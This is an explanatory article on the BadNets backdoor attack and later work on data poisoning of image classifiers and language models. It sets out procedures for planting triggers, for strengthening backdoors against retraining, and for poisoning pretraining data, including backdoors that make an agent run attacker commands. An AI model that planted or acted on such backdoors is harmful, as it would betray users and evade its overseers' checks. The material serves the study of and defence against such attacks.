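# BadNets (2017): planting hidden backdoors in neural networks through poisoned training data

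## The threat: a neural network trained or supplied by someone else

Whoever trains a neural network can plant a backdoor in it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a particular feature the attacker chose in advance. For example, a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor can label every ordinary stop sign correctly but label a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed-limit sign.

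*BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg of New York University, is the standard account of the attack. They call a network that contains a backdoor a "BadNet". They built some for handwritten digits and others for traffic signs, and tried one on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office. They worry about customers who need a network but don't train it themselves. In 2017, training a good image classifier could take weeks on many processors, more computing power than most businesses had, so customers sent the job to a cloud provider or downloaded a network that someone else had already trained. As a sign of the demand, they note that the price of an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors hit its ceiling of $144 an hour two days before that year's deadline for NIPS, the largest machine-learning research conference.

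### Classifiers, weights and borrowed models

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For an image classifier the input is a long list of pixel values and the output is a list of probabilities, one per class; the class with the highest probability becomes the label. In between lie layers of simple units, the neurons. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by a table of weights, adds an offset and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function φ:

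aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the list of numbers that layer i produces, wᵢ is that layer's table of weights and bᵢ is its list of offsets. The architecture is the number of layers, their sizes and the function φ. The w's and b's are the parameters, which people loosely call the weights, and they hold everything the network has learned. Two networks with the same architecture can behave quite differently because their parameters differ, and nobody can read those millions of numbers the way a programmer reads code.

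To train a network, the trainer collects examples with known labels, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels, summed over the whole training set. Finding the best possible weights for a large network is impractical, so the algorithms are heuristic, and settings such as the size of each adjustment affect the final weights. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs the network labels correctly, measured on a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training. High clean accuracy is evidence only about inputs that resemble the validation set, and the attack depends on this limitation.

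Much of what an image network learns is reusable. Its convolutional layers, which sweep small filters across the picture, respond to edges and simple shapes that are as useful for recognizing Swedish road signs as American ones. A user can therefore keep those layers from a pre-trained model and retrain only the last few layers on a smaller dataset. This is called transfer learning, and it can cut weeks of computation to a few hours on a single graphics processor. It was already common in 2017, when Gu and colleagues pointed to one paper on the technique that had over 1,300 citations.

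### How a backdoor differs from other attacks

Attacks on machine learning are older than deep learning, and many attacks on training data aimed simply to make a model worse. For instance, someone who can influence a spam filter's training data can make it block legitimate mail. But the damage from this kind of data poisoning is noticeable, which is a problem for the attacker. Gu and colleagues cite an attack by Shen, Tople and Saxena on a system in which many users contribute data to one shared model. By poisoning 10% of the training data, the attacker could make the model misclassify a target class 99% of the time. Anyone testing that model on a validation set would notice the errors, and it would probably never go into service.

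An attacker who uses adversarial examples doesn't tamper with the training. They alter an input, often too slightly for a person to see, until the model gets it wrong. One such attack closely resembles the stop sign with the sticky note. Evtimov and colleagues computed stickers that make a normally trained network misclassify a stop sign. Those stickers have to be designed to fool the network, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor can pick an unremarkable sticker and train the network to respond to it. Gu and colleagues regard adversarial examples as bugs in models that nobody has tampered with. They expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixes those bugs, because recognising some property of an input and treating that input specially is a normal use of a neural network.

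The line between these definitions is not always clear. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a backdoor research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, describes "natural" Trojans, which are shortcuts that a model picks up from its data with no attacker involved, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker who discovers one can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Someone who finds such a weakness in a finished model may be unable to tell whether anyone planted it.

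### What the attacker has to achieve

The threat model in *BadNets* has two parties, a user and a trainer. The user fixes the architecture and sends a description of it to the trainer, together with a training set. The trainer sends back weights, Θ′. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so she holds back a validation set V, measures the accuracy A of the returned network on it, and accepts the network only if

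A(Θ′, V) ≥ a∗

where a∗ is a target she has set. It might come from her knowledge of the field, from a simpler model that she trained herself, or from a service contract with the trainer.

An honest trainer would return weights Θ∗. The attacker returns others, Θadv, which must meet two conditions. Write F(x; Θ) for the label that the network with weights Θ gives to input x. Let P(x) be 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not, and let l(x) be the label that the attacker wants for x. Then:

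1. A(Θadv, V) ≥ a∗
2. For every x with P(x) = 1, F(x; Θadv) = l(x) ≠ F(x; Θ∗)

The backdoored network must meet the user's accuracy target on the validation set V, and it must give every input with the trigger the attacker's label instead of the one an honestly trained network would give. The attacker never sees V, but a network that does well on ordinary training data will usually do well on V too, because V also contains ordinary inputs. Meeting one condition hardly interferes with meeting the other, because they concern different inputs.

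In what Gu and colleagues call a targeted attack, the label l(x) is a specific one, as when a stop sign with a sticker is classified as a speed-limit sign. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. Taken literally, the condition on triggered inputs is very strict. It must hold for every such input, and it rules out cases where the honest label is the one the attacker wants. For the stop-sign attack, P therefore has to mean "a stop sign with the sticker" and not just "a sticker". Experiments measure how closely a real network meets the condition by its attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants.

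The fixed architecture makes the attacker's job harder. Otherwise, the attacker could add a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to override the answer when the trigger appears. But the user would notice these additions to the design she specified, so the attacker has to make the original network detect the trigger by choosing its weights alone.

Gu and colleagues allow the attacker to make "arbitrary modifications to the training procedure", such as adding examples with false labels, changing the settings of the learning algorithm, or writing the weights by hand. They mostly used data poisoning, but their attacker is not limited to it. Earlier work on poisoning usually gave the attacker control over a fixed share of the data and none over the algorithm. That assumption suits models cheap enough for people to train themselves better than models trained entirely by a contractor.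 Because the attacker in BadNets has more control, its success does not show that someone who can only slip a few examples into another person's dataset would also succeed.

The user, by comparison, knows very little about the network. She checks one accuracy figure and does not watch the training. She also has no clean copy of the network to compare with the delivered one, as Liu, Xie and Srivastava pointed out in *Neural Trojans* (2017). Networks without backdoors also make occasional mistakes, so a single wrong label does not prove that someone tampered with the network.

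### A corrupted model from a repository

In the paper's other scenario, the user downloads a pre-trained model from an online repository, unaware that it contains a backdoor, and adapts it to her own task by transfer learning. She can check the downloaded model on a public validation set, or on a private one if she has it. The attacker needs the adapted model to score well on the new task but make errors on inputs that contain the trigger.

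This attack is harder because the user retrains the network on clean data after the attacker has finished with it. The attacker's goal is also less specific, since the formal condition requires only that the adapted model's output differ from that of an honest model adapted in the same way, without specifying a target label. The new task may have classes that the attacker's network never had. In the paper's test, the attacker's network classified three types of American sign, and the new task had five types of Swedish sign. On the other hand, one corrupted file can reach many users, and the attacker need not know who they are.

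The attacker also doesn't have to be the person who trained the model. Anyone who can replace the model file before it reaches the user has the same power. The 2026 IARPA report adds employees with legitimate access, and mentions press reports that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged model training by tampering with code. The report also describes an attack through the training data. Some large image datasets are lists of files hosted on many web domains. When a domain's registration lapses, an attacker can buy it and serve altered files to everyone who still downloads from it. This attacker is much weaker than the one in *BadNets* and controls only part of the data.

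### Earlier and parallel work

The idea of using a trigger to release something hidden in a network's weights is older than *BadNets*. Geigel (2013) published a proof of concept of a "neural network Trojan" in the *Journal of Computer Security*. Geigel trained a network with a compromised dataset and modified code, so that its weights encoded a malicious payload alongside the data for its proper task. When the network received a specific input, the software interpreted the data as the payload. This attack delivers a hostile program and requires altered code as well as altered weights. A BadNet can do harm without altered code, by producing a wrong label that unmodified software then acts on.

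Neither version of *BadNets* cites Geigel, although the work could be found. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2017), by a group led from Purdue University, cited it the same year and distinguished its own attack from it. In that attack, the attacker downloads a published model, alters it without access to the original training data, and republishes it. This takes minutes to hours, but gives the attacker less freedom in choosing the trigger. The attacker chooses its shape but computes the pixel values from the model, because the group found that an arbitrary logo hardly worked.

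Liu, Xie and Srivastava, at the University of Maryland, imagined a company that buys a face-recognition network for a door lock from a vendor who has trained it to accept a spy's face as that of an authorised person. They tested the idea by training networks that classify handwritten digits to also give a chosen label to a 4 printed in a computer font. The networks did so 99.2% of the time, while their average accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 97.97% to 97.77%. The trigger here is a whole kind of picture, unlike a sticker, which can be added to almost any picture. Their paper cites neither *BadNets* nor Geigel, and the Purdue paper does not cite *BadNets*, which suggests that the three groups had much the same idea independently.

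Reese and colleagues call *BadNets* the first work to introduce backdoor attacks in image classifiers and place the Purdue paper shortly after it. That seems fair, though *BadNets* was only months ahead. Geigel was the first to introduce hidden, triggered behaviour in neural networks generally.

Two papers have the title *BadNets*. The 2017 paper has three authors and the subtitle "Identifying Vulnerabilities in the Machine Learning Model Supply Chain". In 2019 *IEEE Access* published an expanded version by Gu and colleagues, with a fourth author, Kang Liu, and the subtitle "Evaluating Backdooring Attacks on Deep Neural Networks". The threat model is essentially the same in both. The later version discusses the Purdue work and lists its own additions: the transfer-learning attack and a way to strengthen it, the test on a physical stop sign, the discovery of neurons that respond only to the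 trigger, and a security check of model repositories. It also says that the Purdue group studied only fully outsourced training. That description is too narrow, because the attacker in the Purdue paper tampers with models that other people have already published.

### What the authors found in the repositories

A backdoored network is harmless until someone installs it, so BadNets examined how people obtained their models. In 2017 the most popular source was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki for users of the Caffe deep-learning software. It listed 39 models. A typical entry linked to a page with a description, a download address and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash, and a mismatch means that the file has changed.

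Gu and colleagues found 22 linked pages with no hash. For one popular model, Network in Network, the listed hash did not match the file. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. They guessed that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to change the hash, but their point was that nobody seemed to have checked it. An attacker could also edit the wiki to link to a different page with a corrupted model and a matching hash, so even a user who checked the hash would see nothing wrong. Tools could convert Caffe models for TensorFlow, Keras and other systems, so a corrupted model could spread well beyond the Zoo.

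Little had improved by the 2019 version of the paper. The Zoo then had 44 models, and 20 of 27 linked pages gave no hash. The hash for Network in Network was still wrong. Caffe's download script checked hashes properly but failed on 22 of the 27 models, so Gu and colleagues believed that most users downloaded models by hand and skipped the check. They also examined Keras, which downloads its standard models automatically and stores a hash for each, but a bug kept the check from working. When they replaced a hash with zeros, Keras loaded the model anyway. They reported the bug to the Keras developers.

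None of this shows that anyone had planted a backdoor in either collection. It shows that a swapped file would probably have gone unnoticed.

### What a signature proves

The 2017 paper recommends that users get models from trusted sources, over channels that protect files in transit, and that repositories require digital signatures. The author signs a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. A signature offers stronger protection than a hash on a web page, because an intruder who takes over the page can replace the hash but cannot forge the signature. The 2019 version repeats the advice and notes that software distributors already had well-understood systems for this.

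A valid signature shows where a model file came from and that it has not changed since it was signed, but not how the model behaves. In the outsourced-training scenario, the trainer is the attacker and can validly sign a BadNet. An honest trainer could also sign a backdoored model after unknowingly using poisoned data or starting from a corrupted pre-trained model. The 2019 version of the paper therefore limits the benefit of signing to "models trained by trusted authors". For a model from anyone else, the user has to look for the backdoor itself, which the paper calls the more challenging defence.

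Signing would still close some gaps. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company Wiz used weak isolation between customers on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models, to reach both public and private models there. An intruder with that access could start altering weights, and a signature made beforehand would reveal the change to anyone who checked it. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, from the security company Trend Micro, lists "platform-level signing enforcement" among its proposals, which implies that platforms were not consistently enforcing signing at the time. The IARPA report of January 2026 likewise recommends that organisations check a model's provenance. It notes that modern AI development relies heavily on public datasets and other people's pre-trained models, and that no single organisation can practically vet them all.

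### Cases outside research

Researchers have publicly demonstrated many hidden triggers in model weights, but as of January 2026 there is no clear publicly known case of a criminal or a government using one. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild" and that most publicly disclosed cases are academic proofs of concept or fairly simple attempts at poisoning. PoisonGPT, a well-known example, was a demonstration by researchers that a name close to a genuine one could trick users into downloading a tampered model. The programme's teams also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems.

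Attackers already use model repositories to spread malicious code, but this differs from planting a backdoor in a network. A malicious model file runs a hostile program on the victim's computer, and it needs no trigger and no change in what the network has learned. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, also distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with its code. Counts of malicious model files are therefore weak evidence about backdoors, although they do show that attackers upload harmful files to repositories and that people download them. Spammers have also tried to weaken Gmail's spam classifier by poisoning its training data, without using a hidden trigger.

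Recent Microsoft research treats the supply route as a current threat. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to take malicious actions. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reported that researchers had planted a backdoor in an agent by editing its weights directly, without retraining, an attack the 2017 threat model already allowed for. According to Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, the company has not seen this technique used in the wild, though that remark does not cover other kinds of backdoor.

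The lack of known cases is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed one. A backdoor that meets the two conditions in *BadNets* passes the buyer's tests by design, and when it is triggered, the result can look like an ordinary mistake by the model. The detectors that found nothing in the repositories also have known weaknesses, especially on large language models. The record would look much the same whether nobody had bothered to mount the attack yet or a few people had done so carefully.

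## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors by adding falsely labelled images to the training data and then training the network more or less as usual. In their procedure, the attacker

1. picks a fraction p of the training images at random, where p is above 0 and at most 1;
2. copies those images and puts the trigger on every copy;
3. gives each copy the label that the network should produce when the trigger is present;
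4. adds the copies to the original images and trains the network on the enlarged set.

BadNets first tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. With p = 0.5, the attacker adds 30,000 copies, so a third of the resulting 90,000 images contain the trigger. All 60,000 originals stay in the set with their correct labels, so a copied 7 appears once unaltered with the label "7" and again with a bright pixel in the corner and a label such as "8".

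In some attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change the size of each weight adjustment, or the number of images the algorithm processes at a time, to get the training error to settle. Their threat model allows the attacker to change these settings, but an attacker who only supplies data could not.

### Why one network learns both tasks

The training algorithm cannot tell which labels are false. It reduces the loss over the whole enlarged set, which is a sum of two parts:

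Σ L(x, z; Θ) over the original images + Σ L(x′, l(x′); Θ) over the copies

Here L is the loss on a single image, z is the correct label of an original image x, and l(x′) is the attacker's label for a copy x′ with the trigger. A network that doesn't detect the trigger has a high loss on this sum, because an original and its copy differ only in the trigger but need different labels. Weights that respond to the trigger lower the second part of the loss, while the first part keeps the network accurate on ordinary images.

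The attacker cannot add a second network to detect the trigger, so a network designed only to classify images must do both tasks. Detecting the trigger takes little of its capacity, because a bright pixel in a fixed place is very easy to detect. Gu and colleagues also checked that the corner they chose for the pixel was dark in every clean image, so the same input never needed two different labels.

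The correctly labelled originals help the attacker as well as the user. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) with a small MNIST classifier. They put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The rest of the training set consisted of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The trained network labelled only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as "7". When they added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%, and the network still almost never gave that label to digits without the patch.

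Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the first dataset, the patch always appears with a digit from 0 to 4, so either could predict the label "7", and the model's built-in tendency toward small weights favours the digit. When the dataset also includes clean images of the same digits, only the patch predicts that label. This explanation may be incomplete for real networks, but it suggests that the 2017 procedure works so well partly because it keeps a clean original for every poisoned copy.

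### Handwritten digits

The digit-recognition network trained on clean data had two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, and was 99.5% accurate. Gu and colleagues tried two triggers in the bottom right corner of the image, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels.

In the single-target attack, the network was trained to label images of one digit as another whenever the trigger was present. BadNets tested all 90 pairs of digits with a single bright pixel as the trigger. The error rate on clean images was between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for a network trained without poisoned data. On triggered images, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time, and the worst pair was 1s that should have become 5s. The network made fewer errors on triggered images than on clean ones, probably because a bright pixel is easier to recognise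 than a badly written numeral.

The all-to-all attack was more demanding because each triggered digit had to receive the label of the next digit up, so the network still had to recognise the digit. Error averaged 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on clean ones, the latter slightly lower than for a network trained only on clean data. The error was the same with and without the trigger for 6s (0.73%) and 9s (0.99%), as one would expect if the network recognises the digit as usual and the trigger only changes the label it outputs.

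Gu and colleagues also tested the attack with 10%, 33% and 50% poisoned data. These appear to be shares of the enlarged training set, since adding poisoned copies of half the original images gives 33% and adding copies of all of them gives 50%. More poison lowered the error on triggered images and raised it on clean ones, but the attack succeeded at all three levels. The lowest share tested, 10%, still meant several thousand poisoned copies, so the experiment gives little indication of how much poison an attacker needs.

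BadNets then plotted the 16 filters in the first convolutional layer of the all-to-all networks. In both the single-pixel network and the pattern network, some filters seemed to detect nothing but the trigger. The evidence is only visual, but it suggests that part of the ordinary architecture had become a trigger detector.

### Traffic signs

The second set of experiments used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The network was a Faster R-CNN, which finds objects in a picture and classifies them. One part extracts features from the picture, another proposes regions that might contain a sign, and a third classifies each region.

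The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. Gu and colleagues pasted them into the images digitally and scaled them in proportion to the sign. They could not adjust for the sign's angle because the dataset did not record it. For each trigger, they trained one network to label stop signs that had the trigger on them as speed-limit signs.

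| Result (%) | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average clean accuracy | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Clean stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

All three backdoors worked more than 90% of the time. With the yellow square, average accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%, and the flower network was slightly more accurate than the network without a backdoor. With the bomb, accuracy fell by 2.9 points on average and by 12 points on speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues say in their introduction that the loss is less than 1%, using the yellow note as the example, but this is wrong for the bomb.

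Accuracy fell with every trigger on speed-limit signs, the class to which the attacker had added falsely labelled stop signs. The averages partly hide this fall because they are not simple means of the three classes. For the bomb trigger, a simple mean would be 85.4%. A user who checked each class separately would have had a reasonable chance of noticing a problem with the bomb-trigger network, but not of knowing its cause.

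In a second attack, Gu and colleagues gave each triggered training image a randomly chosen wrong label. With the yellow square as the trigger, the backdoored network's accuracy on triggered images fell to 1.3%. A network trained without poisoned data still classified 82.0% of signs with the square correctly, so the sticker accounts for only a small part of the damage. On clean images, the backdoored network's accuracy was 86.4%, 3.6 points below the other network's, a result Gu and colleagues describe as "only marginally lower".

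BadNets found no trigger-detecting filters in the first layer of these networks. It suggests this is partly because signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may build up its detector over several layers. But in the last convolutional layer, three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present.

The best-known result in BadNets comes from a test on a real stop sign. The researchers stuck a standard yellow Post-it note on the sign and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test shows that a backdoor trained on digitally edited pictures can respond to a physical object. But it used only one photograph of one sign, so it doesn't give a success rate or show whether the backdoor works at other distances, from other angles or in other weather.

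Later researchers tested physical triggers more systematically. According to a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, objects such as sunglasses and stickers can be highly effective triggers in many conditions, but how well they work depends on placement, viewpoint and image quality.

### An attacker who can only add data

The attacker in BadNets runs the training and can poison as much of the data as they like. In December 2017, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues at Berkeley, considered a much weaker attacker. This attacker can slip a few examples into someone else's training set, for instance as a member of the data-collection team, but does not know the model's architecture or the rest of the data. The victim then trains the model in the normal way.

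"Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning", another 2017 paper, attacked face-recognition models trained on around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. In the simplest attack, the trigger was a particular photograph of a face, which the attack aimed to make the model identify as someone else. With five poisoned examples, the attack succeeded in all ten repetitions, including on slightly altered versions of the photograph, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

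A trigger that anybody can wear is more useful. With a pair of purple sunglasses as the trigger, 57 poisoned examples gave a success rate of about 90%. That is roughly one image in 10,000, though this fraction slightly understates how much poisoning the attack needs. The dataset has fewer than 500 images per person on average, so 57 extra images make up about a tenth of those labeled as the target person.

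The number of poisoned examples needed also depended heavily on the trigger. When Chen and colleagues blended the glasses faintly into the training images to hide them, the purple sunglasses still needed only 57 examples, but black-framed reading glasses needed about ten times as many. A large pair of the black frames worked 7.25% of the time with 57 examples, while every pair they tried worked more than 90% of the time with 577. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

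Their physical test was broader than the stop sign test. They photographed each of five people from five angles, both in real sunglasses and in real reading glasses. With the sunglasses, the attack reached 100% success for two people after 40 poisoned examples, but was still below 100% for the other three after 200. The attack was even harder with the reading glasses.

So an attacker can succeed with far fewer poisoned copies than the thousands used in BadNets, and does not have to control the training. But the minimum number varies, even for one dataset and one type of object.

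### Poison with correct labels

A weakness of the attacks so far is that anyone who looks at the poisoned images can see the labels are wrong. Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, inspected about 300 images from a poisoned dataset and found around 20 that were plainly mislabelled.

An attacker can avoid changing any labels by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues found that this hardly works. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class, because the network doesn't need the trigger to classify images that already look like their label. They got better results by first altering the images slightly to make them harder to recognise, which made the trigger more useful for classifying them.

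Other researchers have since developed many attacks of this kind. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the disguise generally makes them need more poisoned data and succeed less often than attacks with false labels.

### Number or share

The amount of poison needed matters for large language models because their first stage of training, called pretraining, uses huge amounts of text from the public web. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of that text, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more text.

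Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They ran each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

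The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. To test this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and the rise was above 200 by the end of training. It did not succeed with 100. The 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model, yet the effect was about as strong. At least over this range, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text.

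A plausible reason is that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to undo what the model has learned about the trigger. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same training step, however, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data.

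The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

If this holds for larger models, poisoning gets easier as training sets grow, because attackers have more places to insert the same few documents. But the largest model in the study was far smaller than the leading ones, and its backdoor did no serious harm. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison, and whether backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

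*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the training data, but in its 161 fine-tuning runs on an AI agent, none succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

Clarke and colleagues found that the share of poisoned examples can also matter, and that too high a share can unexpectedly prevent the backdoor. In one of their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model was supposed to answer in German when the prompt contained a certain name. Fine-tuning on 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced no German answers, but adding 100,000 clean examples produced them 72% of the time. When they held the dataset at 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest with 30% poison and absent with 100%. Souly and colleagues would probably not have seen this in their fine-tuning tests, because their data always included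 clean examples of a similar kind. The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. Because of this effect, someone who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

The clearest evidence that 250 poisoned documents may not always be enough comes from a study with two of the same authors. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent runs a command of the attacker's choice on the user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining text and measured the result after later training on clean data. With 250 documents, the success rate was 0% at all three model sizes, from 600 million to 4 billion parameters, although they ran each test only once.

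Poisoning 0.1% of the text did work, but that required roughly half a million documents. With the more effective of two triggers, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. This measure is generous because Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. In single attempts, the largest model produced it about half the time. All three models trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so here the larger models were more vulnerable.

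Their smaller tests do not suggest that a backdoor takes a constant number of poisoned documents or a constant share of the training data. With the other trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the small, middle and large models, each trained on an amount of text suited to its size. These too were single runs, and results this uneven may be mostly noise. Hu and colleagues did not test any model above 4 billion parameters, so it is unknown how many documents it would take to plant such a backdoor in a leading model.

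## How a backdoor survives later training

Retraining a downloaded model on clean data could erase a backdoor, since nothing in the new data reinforces it. Gu and colleagues tested this in what they call their most challenging attack.

### From American to Swedish signs

The attacker trains a BadNet on US traffic signs, as in the attack described earlier, and uploads it to a repository. The user wants to adapt it to Swedish signs, which her dataset divides into five classes: information, mandatory, prohibitory, warning and other. She keeps the convolutional layers unchanged, widens the output layer from three classes to five, and retrains the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images.

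Freezing the convolutional layers preserves the part of the network that detects the trigger. The last of these layers contains the three groups of neurons that fire only when the trigger is present. Because the user never changes the weights that control them, these neurons should respond to the same sticker on a Swedish sign. Gu and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the layer's average activity on clean and triggered Swedish images.

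The user replaces the layers that turned the trigger's signal into a wrong label, but the new layers are trained without the trigger, so they can't learn to ignore it. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the activity passing through it. The neurons that respond to the trigger are almost inactive without it, so the weights leading out of them probably stay near their random starting values. When the trigger appears, these neurons send a strong signal through nearly random weights and disrupt the classification. This explanation is an inference, but it would account for why the attack makes the new network less accurate without steering it to a label the attacker chose.

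For comparison, Gu and colleagues used the same method to adapt a US network trained without a backdoor. On clean Swedish images, this network was 72.7% accurate and the adapted BadNet 74.9%, so a user who tested accuracy on these images would have no reason to suspect a backdoor. The trigger lowered the BadNet's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, to 61.6%, and the other network's by only 2.5 points, to 70.2%.

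The backdoor survived adaptation, but its effect was fairly weak. The adapted BadNet still classified most triggered signs correctly. The US network trained to give triggered signs random wrong labels, apparently the one that was adapted, had classified only 1.3% of triggered US signs correctly. The effect varied between classes. On warning signs, the BadNet's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 40.9% when the sticker was added, but the clean network's also fell, from 68.1% to 50.8%, so the sticker itself caused much of the BadNet's loss. On information signs, the clean network did slightly better with the sticker than without it, while the BadNet lost 11.6 points.

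### Strengthening the backdoor

An attacker who knows which neurons detect the trigger can amplify them before uploading the network. Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights and offsets of the three groups by a factor k. In this network the function φ passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so for any positive k

φ(k(wa + b)) = kφ(wa + b)

Scaling by k makes active neurons k times as active and has no effect on inactive ones. BadNets then adapted each strengthened network to Swedish signs as before.

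| Swedish network | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Accuracy on triggered images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| BadNet, not strengthened (k = 1) | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| BadNet, k = 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 |
| BadNet, k = 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| BadNet, k = 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 |
| BadNet, k = 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 |

Strengthening the backdoor lowers accuracy further on triggered images, but it also lowers accuracy on clean ones. This suggests that the amplified neurons respond at least a little to ordinary signs, because multiplying their weights would have no effect on clean images if they were completely inactive on them. Raising k above 50 gains the attacker almost nothing, because accuracy then falls about as fast on clean images as on triggered ones.

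The abstract of the 2019 version gives the best-known figure for this attack, reporting that the backdoor "causes a drop in accuracy of 25% on average" on the new task. This matches the gap in the table between the honest network's accuracy on triggered images (70.2%) and that of the network strengthened with k = 20 (45.1%). The trigger lowers the strengthened network's own accuracy by 23.2 points, and the plain attack causes a drop of only 13.3 points.

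Gu and colleagues report that this stronger attack lowers clean accuracy by 3%, but their table shows a drop of 4.4 points from the honestly trained network and 6.6 from the unstrengthened BadNet. A user who knew what accuracy to expect would be more likely to reject this network than the unstrengthened one.

### When retraining erases a backdoor

The Swedish test favours the attacker because the user doesn't retrain any of the layers that detect the trigger. *Neural Trojans*, a Maryland paper from the same year, reports a very different result. Liu and colleagues trained backdoored digit classifiers that gave a chosen label to 4s printed in computer fonts, then continued training them on clean handwritten digits. With 12,000 labelled digits, a fifth of the number in the original training set, the average attack success rate fell from 99.2% to 5.9%. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by about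 2 percentage points, but it fell by as much in a network without a backdoor, so the small retraining set was probably the cause.

That backdoor was probably easy to erase. The network had a single hidden layer of 300 neurons, and retraining could change all of its weights. The clean data also included images similar to the trigger. A handwritten 4 looks something like a printed 4, so training on correctly labelled handwritten 4s counteracts the attacker's false label. Clean pictures of Swedish signs don't counteract the false label attached to a yellow sticker in this way. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

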